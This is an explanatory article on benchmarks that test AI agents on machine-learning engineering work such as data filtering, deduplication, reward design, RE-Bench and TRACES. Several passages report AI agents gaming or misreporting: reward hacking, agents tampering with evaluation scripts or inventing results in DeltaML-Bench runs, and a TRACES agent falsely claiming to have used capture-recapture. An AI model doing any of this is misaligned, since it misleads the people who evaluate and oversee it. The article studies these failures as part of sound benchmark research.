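# Benchmarks of AI agents on machine-learning research engineering: data filtering, deduplication, reward design and training recipes

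## The engineering work being tested and the parts of a benchmark

Benchmarks of machine-learning research engineering test AI agents on the work of an engineer at an AI laboratory, such as cleaning text or tuning a training run. The agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal to work towards a goal over many steps. It submits a dataset, training code or a finished model. The benchmark's designers then grade the submission, usually by using it to train a second, much smaller model (the target model) and testing that model.

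AI developers want these measurements partly for safety reasons, since an agent that does this work well can help build its successors. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed using scores on *MLE-bench*, an early benchmark from OpenAI, as evidence under the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all track how far AI systems can act autonomously or do machine-learning research.

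### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. In pretraining, engineers run trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The loss measures the network's prediction error, so lower is better. Engineers track the held-out loss, which is the loss on text they kept out of training.

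Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant or specialist. Engineers first train it to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often then train it on pairs of answers to favour the better one (preference tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

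Most companies keep these details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of a whole model family with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 GPUs, with 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages and about nine for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Those 56 days were mostly spent running a recipe that the team had already settled on using models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The benchmarks test this earlier work, in which engineers run many small trials before committing a large cluster.

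### Filtering

Raw pretraining data comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a lot of it is junk. Filtering means choosing which documents to train on.

The crudest filters are hand-written rules, called heuristics. The Olmo team dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, repeated themselves, or contained stock spam phrases. A language detector removed documents that were not in English. These rules cut the collection by about 85%, from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, without assessing the quality of the content that remained.

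Engineers can use a classifier filter to try to make that judgment. They collect examples of good text and of ordinary web text, train a small classifier to tell them apart, score every document, and keep the highest-scoring ones. The usual tool is fastText, which averages learned vectors for the words and short phrases in a document and needs so little compute that it can run on billions of documents. The results depend mostly on which examples the engineer labels as good. Ettinger and colleagues used chatbot conversations, instruction data, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language.

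A score can also determine how often a document is repeated, not just whether it is kept. The Olmo team sorted its web text by 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then chose how often to repeat each of the 480 bins. In one of the team's illustrations, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

### Deduplication

Web crawls are full of copies, because crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy each other. Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a hash of each document (a short number that depends on the full text) and discards any document whose hash has already appeared. In Olmo 3, this step removed 67% of the remaining documents, reducing the pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion.

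Near copies are harder to detect because two versions of one news story may differ only in the header and still have unrelated hashes. The standard measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, written s here. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences (every run of five words, say) and divides the number of sequences that both documents contain by the number that at least one of them contains. Computing s for every pair is infeasible, since 12.8 billion documents make about 8 × 10^19 pairs.

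MinHash avoids this by applying a hash function to every word sequence in a document and keeping only the smallest value. Each distinct sequence in two documents combined has the same chance of producing the smallest value, and the documents' minimums match only if that sequence appears in both, so they match with probability s. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions reduces each document, whatever its length, to a signature of 100 numbers.

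The remaining problem is to find similar signatures without comparing them all, and this is the job of locality-sensitive hashing. Cut each signature into b bands of r numbers, and treat two documents as a candidate pair if they agree completely on at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, and they fail on every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of becoming a candidate pair is therefore

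1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Here is what that gives for two ways of cutting up the same 100 numbers:

| Similarity s | r = 5, b = 20 | r = 10, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

With r = 5 and b = 20, the procedure catches practically every pair at 80% similarity, but also flags about a fifth of the pairs at 40%. Longer bands nearly eliminate these false positives but miss a third of the real near copies. An engineer or agent has to choose a point on this trade-off, or use more compute on a second check to avoid it. The Olmo team ran a second check, computing the true Jaccard similarity for every pair within each cluster that MinHash found, and then kept the most recently crawled document of each cluster. This removed another 23%. A last pass searched inside documents for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, mostly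 boilerplate, and cut 14% of the remaining text.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found a case where deduplication made models worse. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from a heavily filtered web dataset that still contained many near copies. Models trained on a random sample averaged 44.4 on 22 tests. When the researchers deduplicated the whole dataset before sampling, the average fell to 41.7, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 42.2% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their explanation is that pages with many copies tend to be better. A random sample of the original dataset includes more of those pages, while deduplication gives every page the same chance of being selected.

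### Decontamination

If test questions appear in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. Decontamination means removing those questions from the data before training.

The usual method is an n-gram check, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The engineer lists every n-gram in the test questions, scans the corpus for them, and removes the documents or passages that match. A small n flags unrelated text that shares a common phrase, while a large n misses copies with small changes. For example, a 20-word question contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the tenth word, so a 13-word check misses a copy in which only that word has been replaced. The check also misses paraphrases and translations at any reasonable n.

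Rules tailored to the test can help detect leaked questions. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) searched for documents containing the last sentence of an MMLU question and one of its answer options, reasoning that the last sentence survives formatting changes better than the whole question. They accepted that this would produce many false positives. When they removed the matches and retrained their model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. So the leaked questions this rule could detect had not inflated the score, although the rule would have missed reworded ones.

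### Rewards and training recipes

In reinforcement learning, the engineer's main product is the reward function, which for many tasks is an ordinary program. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, runs code against tests, or counts words to check that the model stayed within a length limit. But training strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, so a reward for passing tests also reinforces writing programs that recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. Raising the measured score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

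Contaminated data can hide a bad reward. Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team cite earlier experiments in which spurious rewards improved a model's scores as much as correct ones did, because the model had already seen the test material before reinforcement learning began. An engineer looking only at the scores would have concluded that a meaningless reward function worked. For their own reinforcement-learning experiments, the team removed problems that overlapped with the model's earlier training data.

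The training recipe is everything else about the run, including the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, details of the architecture, and the loss or reward. Theory offers some guidance on these choices in pretraining but less in post-training, where the Olmo team says it had to run multiple experiments. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours.

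### Why it takes a training run to judge data

Fang and colleagues note that the quality of a dataset is currently defined as the benchmark performance of a model trained on it. Reading samples is a poor substitute for training and testing a model. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of document quality were of only limited use for selecting good training data.

A training run is a fair test of a dataset only if nothing else changes. Before 2024, researchers who proposed a new dataset typically trained their own model on it, with their own architecture and settings, so it was often unclear whether the data or the settings explained the results. DataComp-LM was built to remove that ambiguity. Its organisers fixed the model, training code and hyperparameters at each of five scales, along with a suite of 53 tests, so that only the data varied. Entrants, who were human researchers rather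 than agents, picked a scale and produced a training set, either by filtering a supplied pool or, in a separate track, by mixing in sources of their own. The full pool held 240 trillion tokens of web text. Training took about 26 H100-hours at the smallest scale and about 7,300 at the largest.

The organisers' own trial runs show that intuition is a poor guide to filtering data. At the 1.4-billion-parameter scale, a dataset filtered only with heuristics scored 27.5 on the main measure (an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100). Keeping the pages that the web links to most lowered the score to 26.1, while asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6. The simple fastText classifier scored highest, at 30.2. The choice of "good" examples for training the classifier mattered more than the choice of filtering method. At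 7 billion parameters, a classifier trained to recognise instruction data and plain-language explanations gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for one trained to recognise Wikipedia. Adding Wikipedia, books and other reputable sources improved the weaker web datasets by 1.4 to 2.2 points but lowered the best one's score by 1.6 points.

A reader might reasonably doubt the smallest of these gaps, since the organisers acknowledge that they could not try enough random seeds to measure run-to-run variation.

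 The larger ones, such as the five points between the two classifiers, are harder to put down to chance.

Cost is the other obstacle, so researchers experiment on small models. To check whether the results hold for larger models, Li and colleagues ranked ten data-selection methods at two small scales and again at 7 billion parameters. The small-scale rankings correlated strongly with the large-scale one (0.885 and 0.919). On many exams, however, small models score no better than chance, which hides the difference between good and bad data. The Olmo team therefore measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct answer, per byte of text, which improves smoothly long before accuracy does. To set the proportions of their data sources, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and used this measure to fit a regression that predicted the best mixture.

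A contest that fixes the training recipe can also undervalue a small, excellent dataset that needs a different setting. Fang and colleagues trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model for ten passes over one small dataset. It scored 0.489 with the default weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorisation) and 0.523 with twice as much. With a single pass over fresh data, the default was slightly better.

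### The parts of an agent benchmark

When an agent takes the place of a human entrant, the task has to spell out much that human researchers would take for granted. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) defines a task as a starter repository, a written description and a grader, optionally with a budget. One of its tasks is about splitting materials-science text into tokens. The description states the goal (better scores on 12 sub-tasks), the constraints and the baseline results. The starter repository contains data loaders and working baselines, so the agent doesn't lose time to missing software. The budget is 12 hours and $10 of model calls.

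Scores depend heavily on how much time and how many attempts an agent gets. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours for each and 11.8% with 100 hours. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted.

The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. With the same model, GPT-4o, a harness designed for such competitions earned the 8.7%, while two general-purpose harnesses earned 4.4% and 0.8%. The general-purpose harnesses tended to stop early, sometimes after only a few minutes, though they were instructed to use the full day. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

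Designers must also decide what the agent may change. If it may change only the data, as in DataComp-LM, any gain comes from the data. If it may rewrite the whole repository, the task is closer to real work, but it is harder to tell which skill produced the result.

The outcome verifier scores what the agent submitted, not how the agent worked. It may be as simple as a paper's own evaluation script. Agents sometimes tamper with such scripts or invent results, so many designers add checks, including hard gates that void an attempt. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) scan submissions for hard-coded results, look for saved models and logs with a falling loss, and have a language model review the code. They found gaming in as many as 47.9% of runs in one configuration. They did not measure how often their checks err, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

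The last part of a benchmark is the human reference point, without which a raw score means little. It can be a leaderboard, timed attempts by experts, or a published method. Garikaparthi and colleagues remove a recent paper's method from its repository and divide the agent's score by the paper's reported score, so 1.0 means the agent matched the published result.

### Competitions and published papers

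Research engineering for language models overlaps with two older kinds of agent test. In a Kaggle-style competition, the agent trains a predictor on a supplied dataset and submits its predictions, whereas a filtered corpus or a reward function can be judged only after someone trains another model with it. In benchmarks based on papers, the agent must reproduce or improve on a published result. The papers come from various fields, and few of the tasks involve making a language model.

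MLE-bench, the best-known benchmark of the competition kind, consists of 75 Kaggle contests. An agent earns a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. The best result in 2024 was from o1-preview, which earned medals in 16.9% of contests. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 76.0% for its own system, from a single run with 48 hours per contest, and lists several other recent systems at 50.7% to 70.7%. The differences in hardware and time limits are too small to explain a rise of that size.

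Agents, at least those built on models from 2025, have done worse on tasks based on papers. In ResearchGym, an agent running GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the withheld method of a paper that a leading conference had singled out for recognition. DeltaML-Bench has a less demanding standard, counting any improvement on a paper's published baseline as a success. GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of six-hour runs with a standard harness and 33.9% with one that searches over many candidate solutions. With the second harness, it succeeded in 49.0% of 12-hour runs.

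## RE-Bench: agents and human experts on the same tasks

ResearchGym and DeltaML-Bench take their human reference points from published papers, so neither shows how a person would do on the same task with the same deadline as the agent. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures severe risks from AI, built RE-Bench to make that comparison. It recruited 61 experts, gave them the same problems and machines as the agents, and collected 71 eight-hour attempts, about ten per task. Wijk, Lin and colleagues published the results in November 2024 as *RE-Bench*. One of them, Neev Parikh, discussed the design and findings a month later in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

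### The seven environments

RE-Bench has seven tasks, which METR calls environments.

| Environment | What the agent or expert has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | Write low-level GPU code that computes a given function faster | Runtime |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a fine-tuning script without changing its behaviour | Runtime |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one | Quality of the prediction |
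| Restricted Architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Loss |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a damaged model of about GPT-2's size, with an intact smaller model for help | Loss |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Use reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 answer questions better | How often a larger model prefers its answers to a baseline's |
| Scaffolding for Rust | Write prompts and code around GPT-3.5 so that it solves programming-contest problems in Rust | Success on the problems |

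Of RE-Bench's seven tasks, the Scaling Law task is the closest to choosing a training recipe, and the GPT-2 task is the only one that involves reinforcement learning. None of the tasks requires producing a filtered or deduplicated corpus.

Some of the tasks are deliberately unusual. One requires building a language model without division and other standard operations. Parikh admits that nobody at an AI laboratory has to work this way, but the internet is full of tutorials on building an ordinary language model, and an agent could simply repeat one. Under the restriction, it has to work out what each forbidden operation was for and find a substitute. Fix Embedding is closer to a puzzle. METR shuffled the model's embedding layer, the table that gives each token its list of numbers, so the entry for "dog" now belongs to some other token. Anyone who works out the shuffle can undo it and recover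 the original model.

METR found its experts through professional contacts, leading PhD programmes and its own hiring process, where candidates who had passed earlier rounds did a task as a further test. It matched people to tasks by background, and most did only one. The experts could search the web and use chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agents generally had internet access too, but didn't look things up.

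### From starting code to a score

The Optimize LLM Foundry task illustrates how scoring works. It provides a working but slow script that copies a model, converts it to another format, fine-tunes it and runs it. The script takes 300 seconds and the human reference solution takes 94, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

A sensible engineer would begin by timing each step, since a needless copy or a slow conversion can waste as much time as inefficient training. Dropping the copy leaves the final model as it was. Skipping part of the training would save time too, but the result would be a different model, so METR's tests check that the new script still produces a properly trained one. (The task remains easy to cheat on: *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes it as the most hackable in the suite.)

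METR then converts the runtime to a scale on which the starting solution gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1. For the two runtime tasks, Wijk and colleagues use the logarithm of the runtime, so every halving earns the same credit. With Google DeepMind's figures, a script that takes t seconds scores

(log 300 − log t) / (log 300 − log 94)

Cutting the runtime to 150 seconds scores 0.60, matching the reference solution's 94 seconds scores 1, and faster scripts score above 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the runtime to 47 seconds, which works out to 1.60. Google DeepMind describes this as double the baseline score, but that description fits the runtimes better than the scores, since 47 seconds is half of 94. Even a scale linear in seconds would give only 1.23, well short of double.

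A score of 1 means matching the reference solution, which the task's designer, usually a specialist, spent several days to a week on. The experts had only eight hours per attempt. Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of expert attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference.

Score gains also get harder on the way from 0 to 1, so an agent at 0.5 has done less than half the work of reaching 1. METR chose problems with easy early improvements so that even weak agents would show some progress, and hard later ones so that strong agents would still have room to improve. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that slightly improving on the starting solution is much easier than gaining the same amount further up.

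The Scaling Law Experiment is unusual in hiding the agent's score, because seeing it would give away the answer. The agent therefore can't make many guesses and submit the best, which matters for the comparison with humans. The task is to predict the best way to split a large compute budget between model size and amount of training, and the loss that run would reach. The best split changes as the budget grows, and the agent may train only much smaller models, using up to 10^16 arithmetic operations each. The natural method is to try several splits at each of several small budgets, note which gives the lowest loss, and extend the trend. Small errors grow as the trend is extended. If the best model size rises as a power of compute and the estimated exponent is off by 0.1, the predicted size is off by about 26% at ten times the compute.

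### Many short attempts against one long one

It can do that on most of the other tasks, and the comparison with humans depends heavily on this. METR gave agents and humans equal time rather than equal money. Parikh gave simplicity as the reason. Humans cost far more per hour than agents but use the same GPUs, so a fair comparison by cost would have to vary spending on labour and computing separately. That is hard when each human result takes up a paid expert's whole working day.

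Given eight hours, a human expert works in one go. An agent can do the same, or it can make 16 half-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and keep the best result. Keeping the best of k attempts is called best-of-k. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a good solution in half an hour, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

To estimate a best-of-16 score, METR draws 16 recorded runs at random, takes the highest score, and averages that maximum over many draws. It estimates human scores for longer time budgets the same way. The human score at 64 hours is the average best result among eight experts who each spent eight hours on the task, rather than the result of one expert working for 64 hours.

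This sampling method may cause some of the levelling off at the long end of the human curve. With about ten attempts per task, a draw of eight will often include the best one, and the average can't rise above that best recorded attempt however large the budget. The podcast's host thought the curve was levelling off because the experts were nearing the limit of what the tasks allow.

METR could take a two-hour human score from the first two hours of an eight-hour attempt. But an expert who knows they have eight hours will spend the first few reading. With a two-hour deadline, they would presumably read less and have a higher score when time ran out.

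### Why the curves crossed in 2024

The best agents in the original study ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. Wijk and colleagues found that the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts with two hours per environment. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent at 32 hours.

The agents' fourfold lead after two hours is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts' scores were still so low that even a modest score would be several times higher. The change in who was ahead does need explaining, and Parikh's account of how the agents and experts worked explains most of it.

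The experts spent their first hour or two understanding the code and reading about standard approaches. After that, they made larger improvements and kept making them. The agents wrote a solution within about three minutes and often made some progress within 15, but then got stuck trying variations on their first idea. For all the models METR tested, starting over 16 times scored much higher than one continuous eight-hour run.

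Restarting raises agents' scores, but it doesn't let them build on earlier work as the experts did. An agent's sixteenth attempt begins with no knowledge of the first 15, so extra time adds chances of a lucky run without improving any single run. The agents' scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, while the experts' scores rose much faster after a slow start. With 64 hours, the best agents averaged about 0.6, slightly below what the experts scored in eight.

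Parikh thought the agents had trouble planning far enough ahead and carrying out a long, coherent sequence of steps. He didn't think memory limits were the main problem. METR's harness saved earlier output to files, and the agents hardly ever reread it.

The best way to divide the time into attempts depended on the model and harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in half-hour attempts with Modular, METR's harness, which is a simple loop that lets the model run commands and look at files. o1-preview did best in two-hour attempts with AIDE, which searches through a tree of candidate solutions and edits a single Python file. Parikh suspected that o1-preview was better at answering questions than at acting as an agent, and that AIDE suited that strength, but he called the idea "mostly vibes".

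### What later models scored

Parikh said in December 2024 that he would not be very surprised if agents matched the experts given equal time by the end of 2025. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to judge whether its models are close to automating AI research, and the results it has published since then allow a rough check.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) leaves out RE-Bench's GPT-2 and Rust tasks because they need internet access. On the other five tasks, it gives the model 16 attempts of two hours each, 32 hours in total, and estimates the best-of-16 score from 24 recorded runs. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it uses the average of all attempts instead, because the agent can't see its scores and so can't choose its best attempt.

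Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 by this method, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its Deep Think mode, reached 1.27 in February 2026. Both did at least as well on average as the specialists who designed the tasks. In 2024, the experts' 32-hour score was twice that of the best agent. That agent scored about 0.6 even at 64 hours, so the experts can't have been much above 1.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably about level with them. This isn't a proper comparison, though, because two tasks are missing, including the reinforcement-learning task.

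The gains were also concentrated in two tasks. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, but about the same on the other three tasks. The average score can therefore rise even when models have not improved on most of the benchmark's tasks.

METR itself now uses RE-Bench as one ingredient of its time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete. For that purpose it turns each score into a pass or a fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects the results from METR's public run logs, and the spread is enormous:

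| Model | Share of runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks much weaker here than in its developer's own results. The number of tries explains part of the difference, and the pass mark may too. If a model passes 35% of its runs and all the tasks are equally hard for it, 16 independent attempts will include at least one pass 99.9% of the time. The Stanford figures are closer to what an employer would want to know, which is how often the model completes the work.

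The suite is now nearly saturated at METR's pass mark, with Claude Opus 4.6 failing about one run in 40. Scores on the original scale can still improve, since a script that runs in 47 seconds might be made to run in 40 seconds. Fix Embedding is an exception, because an agent that has unshuffled the embeddings has little left to gain.

Google DeepMind treats a low RE-Bench score as evidence that a model is unlikely to speed up AI research much, because the suite covers a small part of what AI researchers do. A high score doesn't prove that a model would, and the company concluded in February 2026 that a score of 1.27 was still below its alert threshold. But once models do well on the suite, the company can no longer use it to argue that they are unlikely to have this effect, and it needs harder tests.

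### Which way the comparison leans

The results are noisy because there are only seven tasks, but this doesn't favour either side. METR used five of the tasks to evaluate o3 in April 2025, and o3 did worse than some older models. A commenter on *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* cautioned against concluding much from such a small sample, which seems right. Best-of-k adds to the noise because it depends on extreme results. If one of Google DeepMind's 24 runs on a task is outstanding, it will appear in about half of the random draws of 16 and raise the average.

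Clean metrics and fast feedback help the agents. A program that returns a number within minutes makes best-of-k possible, because the agent can try something, look at the score and discard the attempt. Much of the work at an AI laboratory lacks such feedback. If a trial takes a week on a large cluster, nobody can run 16 of them and keep the best, and sometimes there's no agreed number to compare. Wijk and colleagues expect agents to fare worse against humans in real research for reasons like these. Parikh raised a related worry that developers might reach high scores in the future with tricks that work only where restarting is easy.

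The experts' unfamiliarity with the code also helps the agents in the comparison, particularly at two hours, because the experts have to spend part of that time learning the code. An engineer who had worked on it for months wouldn't need to. In that respect RE-Bench compares agents with very able newcomers, while a laboratory deciding whether to hand over work would want to compare them with its own staff.

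At eight hours, the agents scored between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the expert attempts. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the best human performers tended to come from METR's professional contacts, some of whom had experience at leading AI companies. He said METR couldn't recruit many of the strongest engineers because those companies already employ them, and he thought the agents' percentiles would drop if the sample included more such engineers.

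On the other hand, the scores probably understate what the models can do. METR's researchers put relatively little effort into building a harness that got the best out of them, and strongly expected that others could do much better. Parikh pointed to two obvious weaknesses: the agents started each new attempt without anything they had learned in the last one, and they often left their GPUs idle.

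Counting hours instead of dollars also understates the agents' value for money, at least on labour. Parikh guessed, with little confidence, that an agent used between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars of model calls per hour, while the host put an expert's time at hundreds. But an agent that needs 64 hours of attempts to approach one expert's eight-hour result incurs GPU costs for eight times as long, including during the failed attempts.

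## TRACES: tasks and hidden verifiers for data and training work

TRACES, which Apodex released in August 2026, has the filtering and deduplication tasks that RE-Bench lacks. Apodex builds AI for scientific research, according to iTNews Asia's *TRACES puts AI to the test for the next frontier of AI*. The benchmark has 218 episodes, each a runnable instance of a task. More than half concern gene therapy, drugs and clinical trials, and the other 97 cover making language models.

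Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Apodex Discovery* that AI organisations routinely give data and training work to research engineers. This work also suits a benchmark because a program can grade a deduplication pipeline on demand, whereas a proposed drug may take years to test.

### The eleven language-model tasks

| Family | Task | Episodes | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
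| Data | Procurement | 6 | Assemble a pretraining corpus from several sources on a fixed budget |
| Data | Quality filtering | 2 | Train a model that grades documents on several kinds of quality |
| Data | Deduplication and decontamination | 3 | Build a pipeline that removes copies and leaked test data |
| Data | Benchmark construction | 16 | Write test questions that strong models struggle with |
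| Training and systems | Pretraining speedrun | 3 | Edit a training script to reach a target loss sooner |
| Training and systems | Reinforcement-learning recipe discovery | 4 | Find a recipe that improves a model's held-out performance |
| Training and systems | Solution-verifier authoring | 4 | Write a program that judges solutions to problems |
| Training and systems | Solution selection and ranking | 22 | Pick or rank code fixes without seeing the tests |
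| Training and systems | Operator alignment | 33 | Find low-level numerical routines that don't match their originals |
| Training and systems | Inference determinism repair | 3 | Make a model server give identical outputs every time |
| Training and systems | Software-agent training | 1 | Fine-tune a model to fix real software bugs |

Operator alignment and solution selection, which are both about checking code, account for 55 of the 97 episodes. The tasks closest to an engineer's work on data and recipes have two to six episodes each, so one unusual episode can shift a task's average a lot.

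Each TRACES episode has its own data, budget, permitted tools and hidden answer. The agent works in an isolated environment and is told what counts as success, but it sees neither the exact scoring formula nor the data behind it. It also never receives the outcome verifier's result, so it can't use the best-of-k tactic that helped agents on most of RE-Bench. Instead, it has to build and rely on its own test, for example by setting aside some of its data.

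### Procurement: estimating a corpus from samples

In the procurement task, the agent can't read the sources in full. It can draw small samples, each of which uses some of its budget, and it can buy packages of documents. Some of the sources are decoys. The agent must assemble a corpus and estimate how many unique, high-value documents the whole collection holds and how many tokens they contain after deduplication. The verifier combines the accuracy of the estimate, the detection of decoys, the quality of what the agent procured and how efficiently it spent the budget.

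Sources often carry copies of each other's documents, so adding up their sizes would overstate the total. The instructions require the agent to use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch some more. If few animals in the second catch are marked, the population must be large.

Wang and colleagues describe two attempts at one episode by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In the first, the agent drew about 30 documents from each source, had a language model rate them, and assumed that each source held about 100 documents. It estimated that there were 108 high-value documents in all, but there were 1,505. It claimed in its answer to have used capture-recapture, but it had not done that calculation.

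The second attempt followed a written critique of the first. This time the agent drew 450 documents from the largest source and counted repeats. It found 391 distinct documents, of which 336 had turned up once and 51 twice. A standard formula, the Chao1 estimator, adds an allowance for unseen documents to the number of distinct ones:

391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

The source did hold 1,498 documents, though the exact match is partly luck, since the usual formula gives a standard error of about 200. Yet the agent's overall estimate was 2,471, which is 64% too high. That is close to the number of documents of any quality in the sources, so the agent seems to have stopped discounting for low-value ones. Its estimation score rose from 0.05 to 0.30, while its efficiency score fell because the extra sampling used budget.

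### Quality filtering: three kinds of label

In the filtering task, the agent submits a trained scorer, a model that predicts a document's quality on several dimensions, rather than a filtered corpus. The verifier runs the scorer offline on hidden documents and compares its predictions with reference scores. It also measures speed, which matters for a pretraining filter, and gives zero to a scorer that is too slow.

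Wang and colleagues use a different statistic for each kind of quality label. They use correlation for labels that spread widely over the scale. A filter keeps the highest-scoring documents, so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. A scorer that rates every document one point too high would still choose the same documents, and its correlation with the labels would not change.

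Correlation can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In an invented set of 100 documents, 98 have the label 4, one has a 3 and one has a 5. A scorer that gives 4 to the 98, 4.1 to the document labelled 3 and 3.9 to the one labelled 5 has a correlation of −1 with the labels, the worst possible, because the two documents not labelled 4 determine the whole result. Its mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and label, is only 0.022. The verifier uses mean absolute error when labels vary this little.

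That statistic would be useless for rare problems. If 1% of documents contain personal data, a scorer that always answers "no" has a mean absolute error of only 0.01 but finds none of them. The verifier therefore uses detection scores for rare labels. A common one is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that have the problem) and recall (the share of documents with the problem that the scorer flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a scorer that finds nothing gets zero.

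The three statistics aren't directly comparable, and lower is better for one of them, so the verifier rescales each one before combining them. Wang and colleagues mention only correlation when describing their published filtering scores, so it isn't clear how much the other two statistics contributed.

An attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to judging text. In both episodes, the most common cause of a zero was that the agent built its scorer on a pretrained model and left that model in a folder the grading machine couldn't reach. A colleague would point this out and the engineer would fix it in minutes, but packaging software so that it runs elsewhere is also part of the job.

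A more basic weakness is that the verifier only checks whether the agent's scorer agrees with a set of reference scores, without training a target model on the filtered data. The agent's work can therefore be no better than those scores. If the TRACES reference scores are as limited a guide to good training data as human judgments were in DataComp-LM, an agent that found a better measure of quality would lose marks for it. The advantage is that comparing scores takes far less compute than even a small pretraining run.

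### Deduplication: copies, leaks and good documents lost

In the deduplication task, the agent receives a post-training dataset containing duplicates and leaked test data, and submits a pipeline to remove both. The verifier scores the pipeline by combining its F1 score for finding duplicates, its recall for leaked test data and the rate at which it removed documents it should have kept. The three episodes differ in difficulty.

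In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are surplus copies. The pipeline removes 1,200 documents, including 900 of the copies. Its precision is 900/1,200, or 0.75, and its recall is 900/1,000, or 0.90, which gives an F1 of 0.82. It also removes 300 of the 9,000 documents worth keeping, or 3.3%.

To compute any of this, the verifier needs a list of which documents count as duplicates. Exact copies are easy to identify, but somebody has to decide whether two news stories that share 70% of their text are duplicates. An agent with a sensible but different threshold would lose marks. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they decided this. They also don't say whether the agent can read the test set it has to protect. If it can't, it has to guess which documents look like test questions, which is much harder than matching known text.

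As with filtering, no model is trained on the resulting data. The verifier would therefore give full marks for removing every copy even when doing so makes models worse, as Fang and colleagues found with a heavily filtered dataset. The task tests whether an agent can deduplicate to a specification, but not whether it can decide if deduplication is worth doing.

### Recipe discovery: a verifier replaced by an estimate

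Recipe discovery is one of the few TRACES tasks intended to be scored on a trained model's performance. The agent gets a small-scale version of a reinforcement-learning problem and a limited budget for experiments, then submits a recipe. In principle, the verifier measures how much the recipe improves held-out performance over a baseline recipe, then applies penalties for reward hacking and for cost.

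The agent's own experiments are only a proxy for that result. If it tries 20 recipes and picks the one with the largest gain on a small run, part of that gain will be due to luck, and the recipe may also behave differently in the official test. Measuring the improvement on held-out data helps avoid rewarding the agent for luck.

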